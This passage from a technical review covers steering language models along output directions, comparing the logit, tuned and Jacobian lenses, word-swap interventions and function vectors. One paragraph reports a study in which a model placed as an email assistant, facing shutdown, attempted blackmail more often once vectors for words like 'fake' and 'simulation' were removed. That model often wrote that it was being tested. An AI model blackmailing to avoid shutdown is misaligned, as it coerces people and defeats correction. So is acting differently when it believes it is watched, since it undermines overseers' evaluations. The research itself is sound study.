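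The comparison does not include the raw unembedding vector γ(y), so we cannot tell how much the pseudoinverse helped. It also covers only four models, and methods that use the logit lens do not always work on other models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa, a method meant to make answers more factual. DoLa adjusts the final probabilities by comparing them with logit lens readings from an earlier layer, without changing the layers themselves. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% on the first Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% on Pythia 6.9B. On the other eight models, accuracy stayed the same or fell.

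### Early and late layers

Bhalla and colleagues also steered GPT-2-small towards beauty, coffee and dogs at each of its 12 layers. With α fixed, the lens methods succeeded much more often at later layers, while autoencoders and probes worked about equally well at most depths. When α was increased substantially, the success rates of the lens methods and the steering vectors approached 100% at every layer.

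If the direct path were the only one, a given vector would have the same effect whichever layer it was added to. The experiment does not test this cleanly, because the edit sets the target logit relative to the largest logit at that layer, so the added vector can differ between layers even when α is fixed. Bhalla and colleagues report that the size of the edit varied with depth, so some of the advantage of late layers could come from longer vectors.

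*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives better evidence that later layers respond to an added vector. Billa added tiny random vectors to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and measured how much the logits changed per unit of added length. On arithmetic prompts, the change was about 2.5 times as large for vectors added at layer 18 as for those added at layer 24. If the vectors affected the logits only through the direct path, the two changes would be equal, so the layers in between must have altered the effect. However, a result for random vectors is weak evidence of how those layers treat an output direction.

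### What Billa's steering vectors contain

Billa's main result concerns steering vectors computed from hidden states, so it does not test whether unembedding vectors steer the model in middle layers. For each layer, Billa took prompts whose correct next word was a chosen target, such as "Europe", and prompts with a different answer, such as "Asia". The steering vector was the first group's average hidden state at that layer minus the second group's. Billa then added it to prompts from the second group and measured how much the target word's probability rose. Billa used the output matrix only to predict whether this would work.

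The predictor is the logit lens's accuracy at each layer, the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next word first. Across 24 two-answer concepts in Gemma-2-2B, peak accuracy over the layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the largest steering effect. On four other models, the correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. These figures are inflated because many concepts had near-zero lens accuracy and near-zero steering effect. For concepts with lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed above 0.8 on the other three models.

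Billa also applied the final normalisation and output matrix to the steering vector itself and checked how highly the target word ranked among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens.

| Concept | Best lens accuracy at any layer | Largest rise in target probability | Rank of target word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 | 3 |
| metal / wood | 0.38 | 0.167 | 1 |
| singular / plural | 0.14 | 0.050 | 1 |
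| even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 | 15,198 |
| natural / artificial | 0.00 | 0.000 | 220,916 |

In the even/odd row, which is the most informative, the lens decoded the right answer fairly often, but the steering vector did not point towards the target word's vector in the output matrix, and steering failed. So alignment with output directions seems to matter for changing the next word, even when the steering vector is taken from activations.

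Billa explains this with the approximation C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d), where h is the residual stream vector, d the steering vector and C the final normalisation followed by the output matrix. This describes the direct path, but it can only be rough because RMSNorm gives the same result for d and 2d. The steering effect depends on the length of d but C(d) does not, so C(d) can show which words d favours but not by how much.

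For five broader families of prompts, such as arithmetic and geography, lens accuracy on Gemma-2-2B was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed the same pattern. At layer 13, the middle of the model, Billa's vectors changed the target's probability by 0.006 for arithmetic and had no measurable effect for the other four families. Billa also steered Gemma from "London" towards "Paris". At layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with Paris, but at layer 13 its text did not change.

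The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Billa reports different figures in different places. For "he" against "she", the rise in probability is 0.012 in the discussion but 0.151 in the list of concepts, both at a lens accuracy of about 0.5. Depth is also a confounder, because lens accuracy and the steering effect both tend to rise towards the end of the network. Their correlation across the five families fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after Billa controlled for layer number, although the first figure is a rank correlation and the second is not.

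The failure at layer 13 is not evidence that adding an unembedding vector there would fail. An average difference between hidden states at layer 13 may contain almost no component along the target's output vector, and so have little direct effect on the target. The unembedding vector of "Paris", by construction, has a large direct effect on "Paris" from any layer. Billa did not try adding an unembedding vector at layer 13.

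Steering in a middle layer can work. Im and Li changed behaviours such as refusing requests by adding mean differences at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers. Billa's main experiments instead test whether steering produces one particular next word, so the result does not show that middle layers are bad places to steer in general.

### Token embeddings against activation differences

Turner and colleagues developed a method called Activation Addition, which needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It records the residual stream for each prompt at a chosen layer, subtracts one from the other, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result at the same layer when the model processes new text.

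They also tested whether the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" works merely because it contains the two words' token embeddings. In GPT-2-XL, adding the difference between the activations at layer 20, multiplied by 10, made the completions angry and abusive. Adding the difference between the token embeddings at the same layer, also multiplied by 10, had at most a very small effect. GPT-2 uses one matrix for input and output, so the second vector was also a difference between unembedding vectors.

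This is weak evidence that an output direction can fail in a middle layer. Early vectors in GPT-2-XL are much shorter than those at layer 20, and Turner and colleagues used the same multiplier for both, so the embedding difference was probably much shorter than the activation difference. They judged the result by reading sample completions. GPT-2's tokenizer also splits "Anger" into "Ang" and "er", and "Calm" into "Cal" and "m". The token embeddings of these fragments may have little to do with anger, whereas by layer 20 the model has had many layers to combine them into words.

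The token position where the vector is added matters even more. Turner and colleagues add their vectors near the start of the prompt, while the model generates new words at the end. The direct path changes the logits only at the positions where a vector is added, so unless the prompt is very short, the vector can affect the first generated word only through attention. An unembedding vector has no special advantage on this route, because later layers process it with their own weights, not with the output matrix.

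This could explain why the best layers differ so much between studies. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, with the vector for " weddings" minus the vector for a space. Steering already worked at the first layer, improved up to layer 6 and then declined. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. When a vector is added at the front of the text in an early layer, attention can carry it forward in many of the remaining layers. The lens edits of Bhalla and colleagues, which raise a word's logit, worked better in later layers.

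The result at the first layer also shows that an output vector can steer for a different reason. The steering vector there is a difference between token embeddings, which in GPT-2 are also unembedding vectors. It works because the first layer normally receives token embeddings and the later layers can process them like any other word. Lopardo and colleagues found that a word's two vectors are nearly perpendicular in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the unembedding vector of " weddings" would not have this advantage at the first layer of such a model.

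### Does the causal inner product help in a middle layer?

None of these experiments added Cov(γ)^(−1)γ_W in a middle layer, so they cannot show whether it steers better there than γ_W does. Park and colleagues added this vector only to the final context embedding, and Nguyen and Leng used the covariance at earlier layers only to weight differences between activations.

The edits of Bhalla and colleagues are the closest substitute. If they had raised the logit of "queen" and lowered that of "king" by the same amount, the full pseudoinverse would have added a multiple of

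(Σ γγ^T)^(−1) (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

This is the covariance recipe for one word pair, except that the matrix is computed without subtracting the mean unembedding vector. In the four-word model, the recipe gives a multiple of (1, −1), which leaves the odds of French against English unchanged, while the expression above gives a multiple of (1, −1.5), which lowers them. Bhalla and colleagues raised single words or small groups of words, not differences between counterfactual pairs, so their success rates do not show whether such a vector would leave other concepts unchanged.

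The theory makes only a partial prediction. Adding αλ_W at layer ℓ changes the final sum by αλ_W + r, where r is the resulting change in what later layers add. The αλ_W term leaves the odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged, as it does at the last layer. But r · γ_Z need not be zero, so a later layer that responds to the change in gender can still change the language. If r is small, λ_W should affect separable concepts less than γ_W does, particularly in models like Gemma-2B, where the ordinary dot product between such concepts is often large. If r is large, the advantage of λ_W at the last layer may hardly matter.

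A fair test would separately add γ_W, λ_W, an activation difference and a random vector at the same layer and position. It would scale each vector until all four changed the target concept equally, then compare how much they changed other concepts. Repeating the test at several layers would show where any advantage of λ_W disappears.

### Likelier words and changed behaviour

The experiments on single words show that output vectors can promote words. Behaviour is harder to steer, because many words can express it and none may be specific to it. Bhalla and colleagues tried three broader concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B: religious language, female-gendered language and French.

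For the logit lens, they chose ten words each for religion and gender, such as "holy" and "she", and raised their logits together. They did not try French, since no short list of words can represent the whole language. Park and colleagues' English⇒French direction, computed from the differences between many word pairs, would have been a natural candidate.

No method worked consistently across the concepts and models. Steering with the logit lens tended to produce plausible answers that included the concept. For example, one steered model said it loved photographing God's creation and was a fan of Jesus. Autoencoder features more often caused repetition or nonsense, such as a claim that the piano is "a Christian Muslim". Asking for the concept in the prompt generally worked better than any of the internal edits, especially for French.

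These results are still closer to evidence of word promotion than of changed behaviour. The religion and gender tests used keyword detectors to judge whether steering had succeeded, so a model that wrote "she" more often would pass even if the rest of the text described a man. The French test measured the language of the whole output, but it has no result for the lens method.

Bhalla and colleagues found that the lens edits and the autoencoder edits for a topic were nearly perpendicular, even when both succeeded in producing the same words. They suggest that autoencoders, probes and steering vectors favour information about the text so far, while the lens methods favour the next word.

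### The cost in fluency

For an edit of a given size, the lens methods steered the model the most but also reduced the coherence of its text the most. Bhalla and colleagues measured coherence by having Llama-3.1-8B score how grammatical, consistent and relevant the text was, and these scores correlated well with human ratings. Even the smallest lens edits lowered the scores noticeably. At a given success rate, however, the lens methods produced the most coherent text of the internal methods on the single-word topics.

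The range of edit sizes that steer the model without making its text incoherent can be narrow. In one example from Gemma-2-2B, a logit lens edit of size 0.6 produced a sensible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica that scored 7 for coherence. In another, an edit of size 0.7 made the model repeat "Yoga", and the text scored 3. Part of each edit was probably the conversion loss described above, which averaged 0.52 on this model before any steering. Prompting avoided most of this damage. When Bhalla and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned models for the topic, they got more coherent text at a given success rate than with any edit.

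Steering with activation differences can also make text less fluent. Turner and colleagues steered OPT, with 6.7 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3-8B towards less toxic text and towards the opposite sentiment in film reviews. They measured disfluency by the text's perplexity under another language model, which is higher when that model assigns the words lower probability.

| Aim | Model | Result without → with steering | Disfluency without → with steering |
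|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | OPT | toxicity 0.134 → 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| Less toxicity | LLaMA-3 | toxicity 0.114 → 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Negative to positive | OPT | success 0.445 → 0.564 | 9.4 → 21.0 |
| Negative to positive | LLaMA-3 | success 0.417 → 0.669 | 6.1 → 15.2 |
| Positive to negative | OPT | success 0.175 → 0.432 | 9.0 → 24.2 |
| Positive to negative | LLaMA-3 | success 0.138 → 0.268 | 5.8 → 8.6 |

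The small change in toxicity on LLaMA-3 had little effect on fluency, but most of the larger changes made the text at least twice as disfluent. A weaker vector can do almost no harm to the model's predictions. With the wedding vector added at layer 16 of GPT-2-XL with a coefficient of 1, perplexity fell by 12.5% on sentences from documents about weddings and by 0.6% on sentences from other documents.

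Perplexity can also fail to reveal the repetition that output vectors cause. Bhalla and colleagues found that their perplexity scores did not match their coherence scores, because highly repetitive text is easy to predict. A model that writes "yoga" twenty times in a row may get a good perplexity score, so a test of unembedding vectors in middle layers also needs a measure that penalises repetition.

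## Can an output direction be carried back to a middle layer?

Adding a short vector v at layer ℓ changes the final sum by approximately J_ℓ v, counting both the direct and indirect paths, where J_ℓ is the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the end of the network. The same matrix can also carry an unembedding vector from the last layer back to layer ℓ.

### The rule for small changes

A small change δ to the vector entering layer k becomes δ + F′_k δ after that layer, where F′_k is the matrix of the layer's slopes. Repeating this from layer ℓ to the last layer gives

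J_ℓ = (I + F′_(L−1)) … (I + F′_(ℓ+1)) (I + F′_ℓ).

If no later layer responded to the change, all the slopes would be zero and J_ℓ would be the identity matrix I. Only the direct path would remain. Leaving out the final normalisation, adding v changes the logit of word y by about

γ(y) · (J_ℓ v) = (J_ℓ^T γ(y)) · v.

So J_ℓ^T γ(y) does at layer ℓ what γ(y) does at the last layer, and J_ℓ^T γ_W does the same for a concept W. Unembedding vectors normally span the whole space, so J_ℓ^T γ(y) equals γ(y) for every word only if J_ℓ is the identity. The logit lens treats J_ℓ as the identity at every layer.

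The final normalisation changes the rule slightly. It multiplies all the changes by a common factor and removes the part of J_ℓ v that points along the final vector, since that part only changes the vector's length, which normalisation resets.

The four-word model shows how much the matrix can matter. Suppose the layers after some middle layer add twice the second coordinate to the first, so that J_ℓ has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The table shows the effect of adding each of four vectors at that layer.

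| Vector added at the middle layer | Change in the final vector | Change in log-odds, queen against king | Change in log-odds, roi against king |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ_W = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| λ_W = (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| J_ℓ^T γ_W = (1, 2) | (5, 2) | +5 | +7 |
| J_ℓ^(−1) λ_W = (3, −1) | (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |

At this layer, unlike at the last one, λ_W makes "queen" less likely relative to "king" and also makes French less likely.

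The vector J_ℓ^T γ_W is the gradient of the gender log-odds, so no other direction raises them faster per unit of length. Its rate is 2.24, compared with 1 for γ_W. But it raises French even more than it raises "queen". It is a direction for reading gender at this layer, and adding it has the same side effects as adding a probe.

To change gender alone, v must satisfy J_ℓ v = λ_W, which gives the last row. Reading directions therefore travel back through J_ℓ^T, and directions for changing a concept travel back through J_ℓ^(−1). The covariance recipe produces the second kind if one applies it to the carried-back word vectors:

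(J_ℓ^T Cov(γ) J_ℓ)^(−1) J_ℓ^T γ_W = J_ℓ^(−1) Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_W = J_ℓ^(−1) λ_W.

In the example, this gives (12, −4), a multiple of (3, −1). The experiments below all use reading directions of the form J_ℓ^T γ(y), so this combination remains a prediction. In practice, inverting J_ℓ magnifies the directions that have little effect on later layers, and with them any errors in the estimate of J_ℓ.

A layer's derivatives depend on its input vector, so every prompt has its own J_ℓ. A direction that works across prompts needs one matrix per layer, which researchers can learn from data or get by averaging J_ℓ over prompts.

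### Learning the map: the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues learn the map. Their tuned lens gives the next-word probabilities

softmax(W_U Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

The square matrix A_ℓ converts layer ℓ's coordinates into those of the last layer. The constant vector b_ℓ stands in for the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. Training minimises the KL divergence D(P_model ‖ P_lens) between the model's predictions and those of the lens, so it needs text but no labels. Belrose and colleagues started each A_ℓ at the identity and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, where possible on text that the model's developers had held out from training.

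They measured the drift that A_ℓ has to correct in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of the residual stream at different layers. After they removed two outlier dimensions, the matrices became steadily less alike as the distance between layers grew. In many models the covariance also changed sharply at the last layer. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with little loss, and the loss was larger where the covariances differed more (the rank correlation between loss and covariance similarity was −0.78). So a direction can probably be carried across a few layers much more accurately than from the last layer to the middle.

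With the tuned lens, the direction that reads word y at layer ℓ is A_ℓ^T γ(y). But the tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final prediction, and it can do this without describing what later layers do with a given direction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found an extreme case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's vectors pointed in nearly the same directions as the raw unembedding vectors, with a cosine of about 0.9. The tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens in those layers, but almost entirely because of b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

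### Averaging the Jacobian: the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues use the average Jacobian instead. For layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where t is the position of the change and t′ is the same or a later position. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, from text that resembles the model's training data. From here on, J_ℓ means this average. The Jacobian lens gives

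softmax(W_U Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

and its vector for word y at layer ℓ is J_ℓ^T γ(y), the direction from the rule above. Gurnee and colleagues call these J-lens vectors. For Sonnet 4.5 they stopped one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, attributes most of the lens's measured advantage to the later positions in this average. When Gurnee and colleagues tested variants of their method, the version restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

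Averaging also removes inconsistent effects. If a direction raises "red" in some contexts and lowers it equally in others, the two effects cancel in J_ℓ.

The two lenses can produce different results because the tuned lens is trained on correlations, while the Jacobian lens measures the effects of small changes. Suppose one coordinate of the vector at layer ℓ is 1 when the text is about Mars and 0 otherwise, and later layers promote "red" whenever this coordinate exceeds 0.5. Across many texts, the coordinate and the score for "red" rise together, so a trained map learns to predict "red" from the coordinate. But a tiny change from 0 or 1 has no effect on "red", so the average Jacobian leaves out this step. On a real question of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens's top word was "color" in the lower middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red"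 first from 38% of the way through the network.

The rule can fail in the same example. A long steering vector could push the coordinate past 0.5 and promote "red", an effect that J_ℓ does not predict.

### How far the corrected directions are from the raw ones

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100, so that layer 50 is halfway through the network. The cosine between each word's J-lens vector and its raw unembedding vector depends strongly on depth:

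- Up to about layer 33, it is close to zero. The J-lens vectors lie in a small part of the space, and none of the three lenses gives readable words.
- Between layers 38 and 58, it climbs to around 0.7.
- In the last few layers, it approaches 1, and the lenses agree on the next word.

At a cosine of 0.7, about half of the squared length of a J-lens vector lies outside the raw direction. Between layers 38 and 58, the two lenses rarely agreed on the top word.

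To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. The Jacobian lens found the intermediate word more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets, though only by a modest margin on factual questions like this one. Gurnee and colleagues add that the logit lens is still very useful in practice and captures much of the same content from about layer 62 on.

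The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next word through most of the network, and the tuned lens was the best. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's poor predictions a strength, since they want it to show what the model is computing rather than what it is about to output.

### Swapping one word's direction for another's

Their main intervention exchanges two words inside the model. To swap "spider" for "ant", they take the part of the residual stream vector that lies in the plane of the two J-lens vectors and write it as

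c₁ v_spider + c₂ v_ant.

They then exchange c₁ and c₂ and leave everything outside the plane unchanged. If the two J-lens vectors have the same length, this also exchanges the two words' lens scores before normalisation. The scores of other words can also change if their vectors overlap with either of the two.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, with a replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap made the answer matching the replacement the most likely next word in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

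In another test, a single swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Swaps mostly failed when the original word's J-lens vector was only weakly present in the residual stream. A number may have a different internal direction from the one the lens assigns to its token.

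Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-lens vectors matter more than other directions for the same concept. They built a separate vector for each concept by averaging differences in activations, then split it into a sum of 16 or 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. In the first test in the table, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. The second test used 90 two-step questions.

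| What the swap exchanged | New item among the five likeliest answers | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the activation difference | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-lens part made up only 6–7% of the squared length of the activation differences in the first test and about 10–15% in the second, but it accounted for most of the effect on the answers.

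The result for naming an item is partly true by construction. The J-lens vectors are the directions with the largest average effect on each word's logit, so the remainder left after removing them should, to first order, have little effect on the words that name the concept. The two-step questions are stronger evidence because the output is a different word from the one whose vector the researchers swapped.

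Even there, the answer could change without an intermediate step. The review points out that the unembedding vector of "Paris" may be close to that of "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, as in the word2vec analogies. Replacing "France" with "China" would then move the output directly towards "Beijing". Gurnee and colleagues tested two swaps at different depths, one of the intermediate word and one of the answer. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier, which is hard to explain if both act through the same direct route.

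### Adding and removing the vectors

To test simple addition, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added the J-lens vector of one word, such as "lightning", at the positions of the user's message. In most trials the model named the word, without having written it earlier in its reply. Attention, rather than the direct path, must have carried the information from the user's message to the reply. Switching off the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully reduced the success rate from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it.

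Removing a J-lens vector had different effects at different depths. Some prompts implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Removing the "France" vector between layers 75 and 92 made the model less likely to write "France". Removing it between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made the model about five times as likely to write "France" when told to name a different country. So in earlier layers a word's direction seems to help the model avoid the word, while in later layers it seems to make the model more likely to write it.

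A larger test removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those of words the model was about to write. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Translation, summarising and writing sonnets got much worse.

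Changing a concept's name does not always change the concept itself. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped the J-lens vectors of "Spanish" and "French". The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The swap used the vectors of the two languages' names, whereas the English⇒French direction of Park and colleagues comes from pairs of translated words. The swap therefore doesn't show whether that direction would switch the language the model writes in if applied at a middle layer.

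In another test, Sonnet 4.5 was placed in a fictional scenario where it worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors of 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180.

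*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is cautious about this result because removing these vectors may mainly stop the model from writing the words, and what a model has written influences what it does next. Some direct effect is still plausible, because the original model never attempted blackmail even when it did not mention a test.

### Do the corrected vectors work better than raw ones?

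The logit lens uses raw unembedding vectors, so comparing the lenses also tests the uncorrected directions from the previous section. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector of the intermediate word changed the model's output distribution about twice as much, by KL divergence, as removing the raw unembedding vector or the tuned lens's vector. Swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer substantially more often on all three model sizes.

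This favours correcting for the later layers, but some of the J-lens swap's advantage may come from making a larger edit. A swap moves the residual stream by an amount that depends on how strongly the stream already points along the two vectors. If it points more strongly along J-lens vectors than along raw ones, the J-lens swap moves it further.

The comparison also measures only how well each vector changes its target, not side effects on separable concepts. The rule does not specifically prevent J_ℓ^T γ(y) from changing those concepts.

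### How much of the activations these vectors explain

A model has more words than dimensions, so its J-lens vectors can together span the whole space, which makes any activation some combination of them. Measuring how much they explain therefore makes sense only with a limit on how many are used. Gurnee and colleagues allowed sums of a few J-lens vectors with positive weights. In the layers from about 38 to 92, adding J-lens vectors improved the reconstruction more than adding random directions did, typically up to about 25 vectors. With that many, the sum explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions did.

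Most of the information at a middle layer therefore lies outside these directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features least aligned with J-lens vectors mostly track grammar and formatting, such as whether a digit is the first in a page range.

The later layers nevertheless respond strongly to the small part that the J-lens vectors explain. In the middle of the network, the position-by-position part of the next layer produced an output about ten times as large for a J-lens vector as for a random direction of the same length. Some of this difference is expected, because multiplying by J_ℓ^T turns every word vector towards the directions to which later layers are most sensitive. The stronger response still helps explain why a small component of a steering vector can produce most of its effect.

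### Words without their own vector

The rule J_ℓ^T γ(y) has the same single-token limit as the last-layer theory. For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens". They asked Claude to write short passages that lead up to a word without using it, and averaged the residual stream at the last position to get μ_w. The template is

t_w = (Σ_ℓ + rI)^(−1) (μ_w − μ),

where μ and Σ_ℓ are the mean and covariance of the residual stream over all the passages and r is a small constant. Sadeghi and Becker used a similar formula for their family of probes.

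A result called Stein's lemma connects the template to the Jacobian lens. If activations x followed a bell-shaped distribution and g(x) were the probability of writing the word, then

E[∇g(x)] = Σ^(−1) E[g(x)(x − μ)].

The left side is the average gradient, which is close to what the Jacobian lens computes, and the right side is proportional to the template. The match is approximate because real activations do not follow this distribution and the model's output depends on more than one vector. Even so, a direction taken from examples and one taken from the output matrix can both estimate the same reading direction.

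Swapping the template of "Tchaikovsky" for that of "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors of the names' first tokens did not. Over 112 swaps, J-lens vectors worked much worse for multi-token words than for single-token words, while templates worked about equally well for both. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes already showed the final answer in early layers.

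### Tests by other researchers

Independent evidence so far is much more limited than Anthropic's own and more mixed. For *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They averaged over 25 passages instead of 1,000, which should make the lens only slightly worse, since Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 passages were enough to beat both other lenses. They also skipped the first four tokens of each passage, where the vectors are unusually long.

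The results varied by test:

- Swapping J-lens vectors changed which item the model named, but only weakly.
- On multilingual prompts, the lens found the intermediate words, and swapping them changed the answers.
- The lens also worked on prompts containing typing errors.
- On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer's own vector always worked better than swapping the intermediate word's vector.
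- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed.

The reviewer suspects that the factual questions were too easy and that pairs like "France" and "Paris" had the direct linear relationship described above. The poetry and arithmetic failures could come from mistakes in the new datasets or from a weaker model. The reviewer is still convinced by the central claim that models store intermediate results along directions the lens can partly find. But the reviewer expects the approximation to cause more problems for interventions than for reading, because removing an imprecise vector leaves part of the concept behind, and steering harder to compensate also increases the error.

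The team also found that, in Qwen, the lens ranked Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" highly on ambiguous text such as puns. Subtracting their J-lens vectors made the model less likely to recognise a pun, continue a rhyme or follow a hint about wordplay. For example, it praised the nutritional value of boiled eggs instead of pointing out the pun in "a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". This is some evidence that J-lens vectors can change how a model handles a text, and not just which word it writes. However, the test used only two hand-picked prompts per category. Steering at any single position did not work, and removing the vectors without steering past zero had little effect.

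On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in a test by a self-described beginner, who wrote the code with an AI's help. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own most likely next word on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium, where the two were about equal at the other layer. Using 150 passages instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the Jacobian lens's median rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

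This result mostly agrees with Anthropic's, since Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens was the worst at predicting the next word. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which makes it hard to beat there. The beginner's second measure is harder to explain. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting each of the five words after the next one, even though its average includes later positions. Neither measure involves unstated intermediate words, swaps or steering, so the test doesn't show whether J_ℓ^T γ(y) steers GPT-2 better than γ(y) does.

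## Do steering vectors found in middle layers work through output directions?

Researchers usually make steering vectors by averaging activation differences or training a vector to improve some score, rather than taking them from the output matrix. Such a vector could still work because part of it lines up with the output vectors of the right words. Billa's results suggest this, since steering worked best for concepts that could be read with the logit lens.

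### Two explanations for a vector's effect

A steering vector may raise the scores of the same words by about the same amount after every prompt. The direct path always works this way, and the indirect path can too, if later layers turn the vector into the same output direction each time. Alternatively, later layers may compute with the vector, so that the words it promotes depend on the rest of the text.

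Suppose we want a steering vector that makes a model give antonyms. The unsteered model tends to repeat the word it has just processed, so the log-odds of "cold" against "hot" are −2 after "hot" and +2 after "cold". A tilt adds the same number c to both. Getting the antonym requires c > 2 after "hot" and c < −2 after "cold", so no single tilt works for both. A single vector that produces both antonyms must therefore change what later layers compute.

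Three kinds of test can separate the explanations:

| Test | Result if the vector tilts the next word | Result if later layers compute with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the answer format, for example which letter stands for which answer | The vector still promotes the old letter | The vector promotes the letter that now stands for the intended answer |
| Remove the part aligned with output directions | Most of the effect disappears | Most of the effect remains |
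| Measure the text many words later | The unsteered model writes similar text if it starts with the same words | The steered text still differs |

The last test needs its control because even a vector that changes only one word can alter everything the model writes after it.

### Rebuilding a function vector from its words

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted vectors for whole tasks. They gave a model prompts with worked examples of a task, followed by a new word, and recorded the average output of each attention head (a unit that copies information between positions). They then inserted each head's average into prompts whose example answers were shuffled and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads, ten of them in the 6-billion-parameter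 model GPT-J.

Adding function vectors at layer 9 of GPT-J's 28 layers, to prompts without any examples, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. These figures count only questions that GPT-J answers correctly when the prompt contains ten examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and a related method on up to 36 models from 14 families. The results varied widely, and many models did not improve.

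Todd and colleagues tested whether output words explain the effect of function vectors. They applied the logit lens to each vector, then searched for a new vector that gave the same probabilities, either for the 100 most likely tokens or for all 50,000, and steered with the new vector instead.

| Task | Words the vector decodes to | Accuracy of the original | Rebuilt from 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
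|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "lesser", "counterpart" | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | "Vanilla", "Copy" | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | "Moscow", "Bangkok" | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | fragments without meaning | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | "received", "changed" | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | "cards", "stocks" | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

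The vector rebuilt from 100 tokens kept most of its accuracy only on capitals, and almost none on antonyms and French. Capitals suit this kind of vector because it can raise the scores of all capital cities, and the model then only has to pick the one that fits the country in the prompt.

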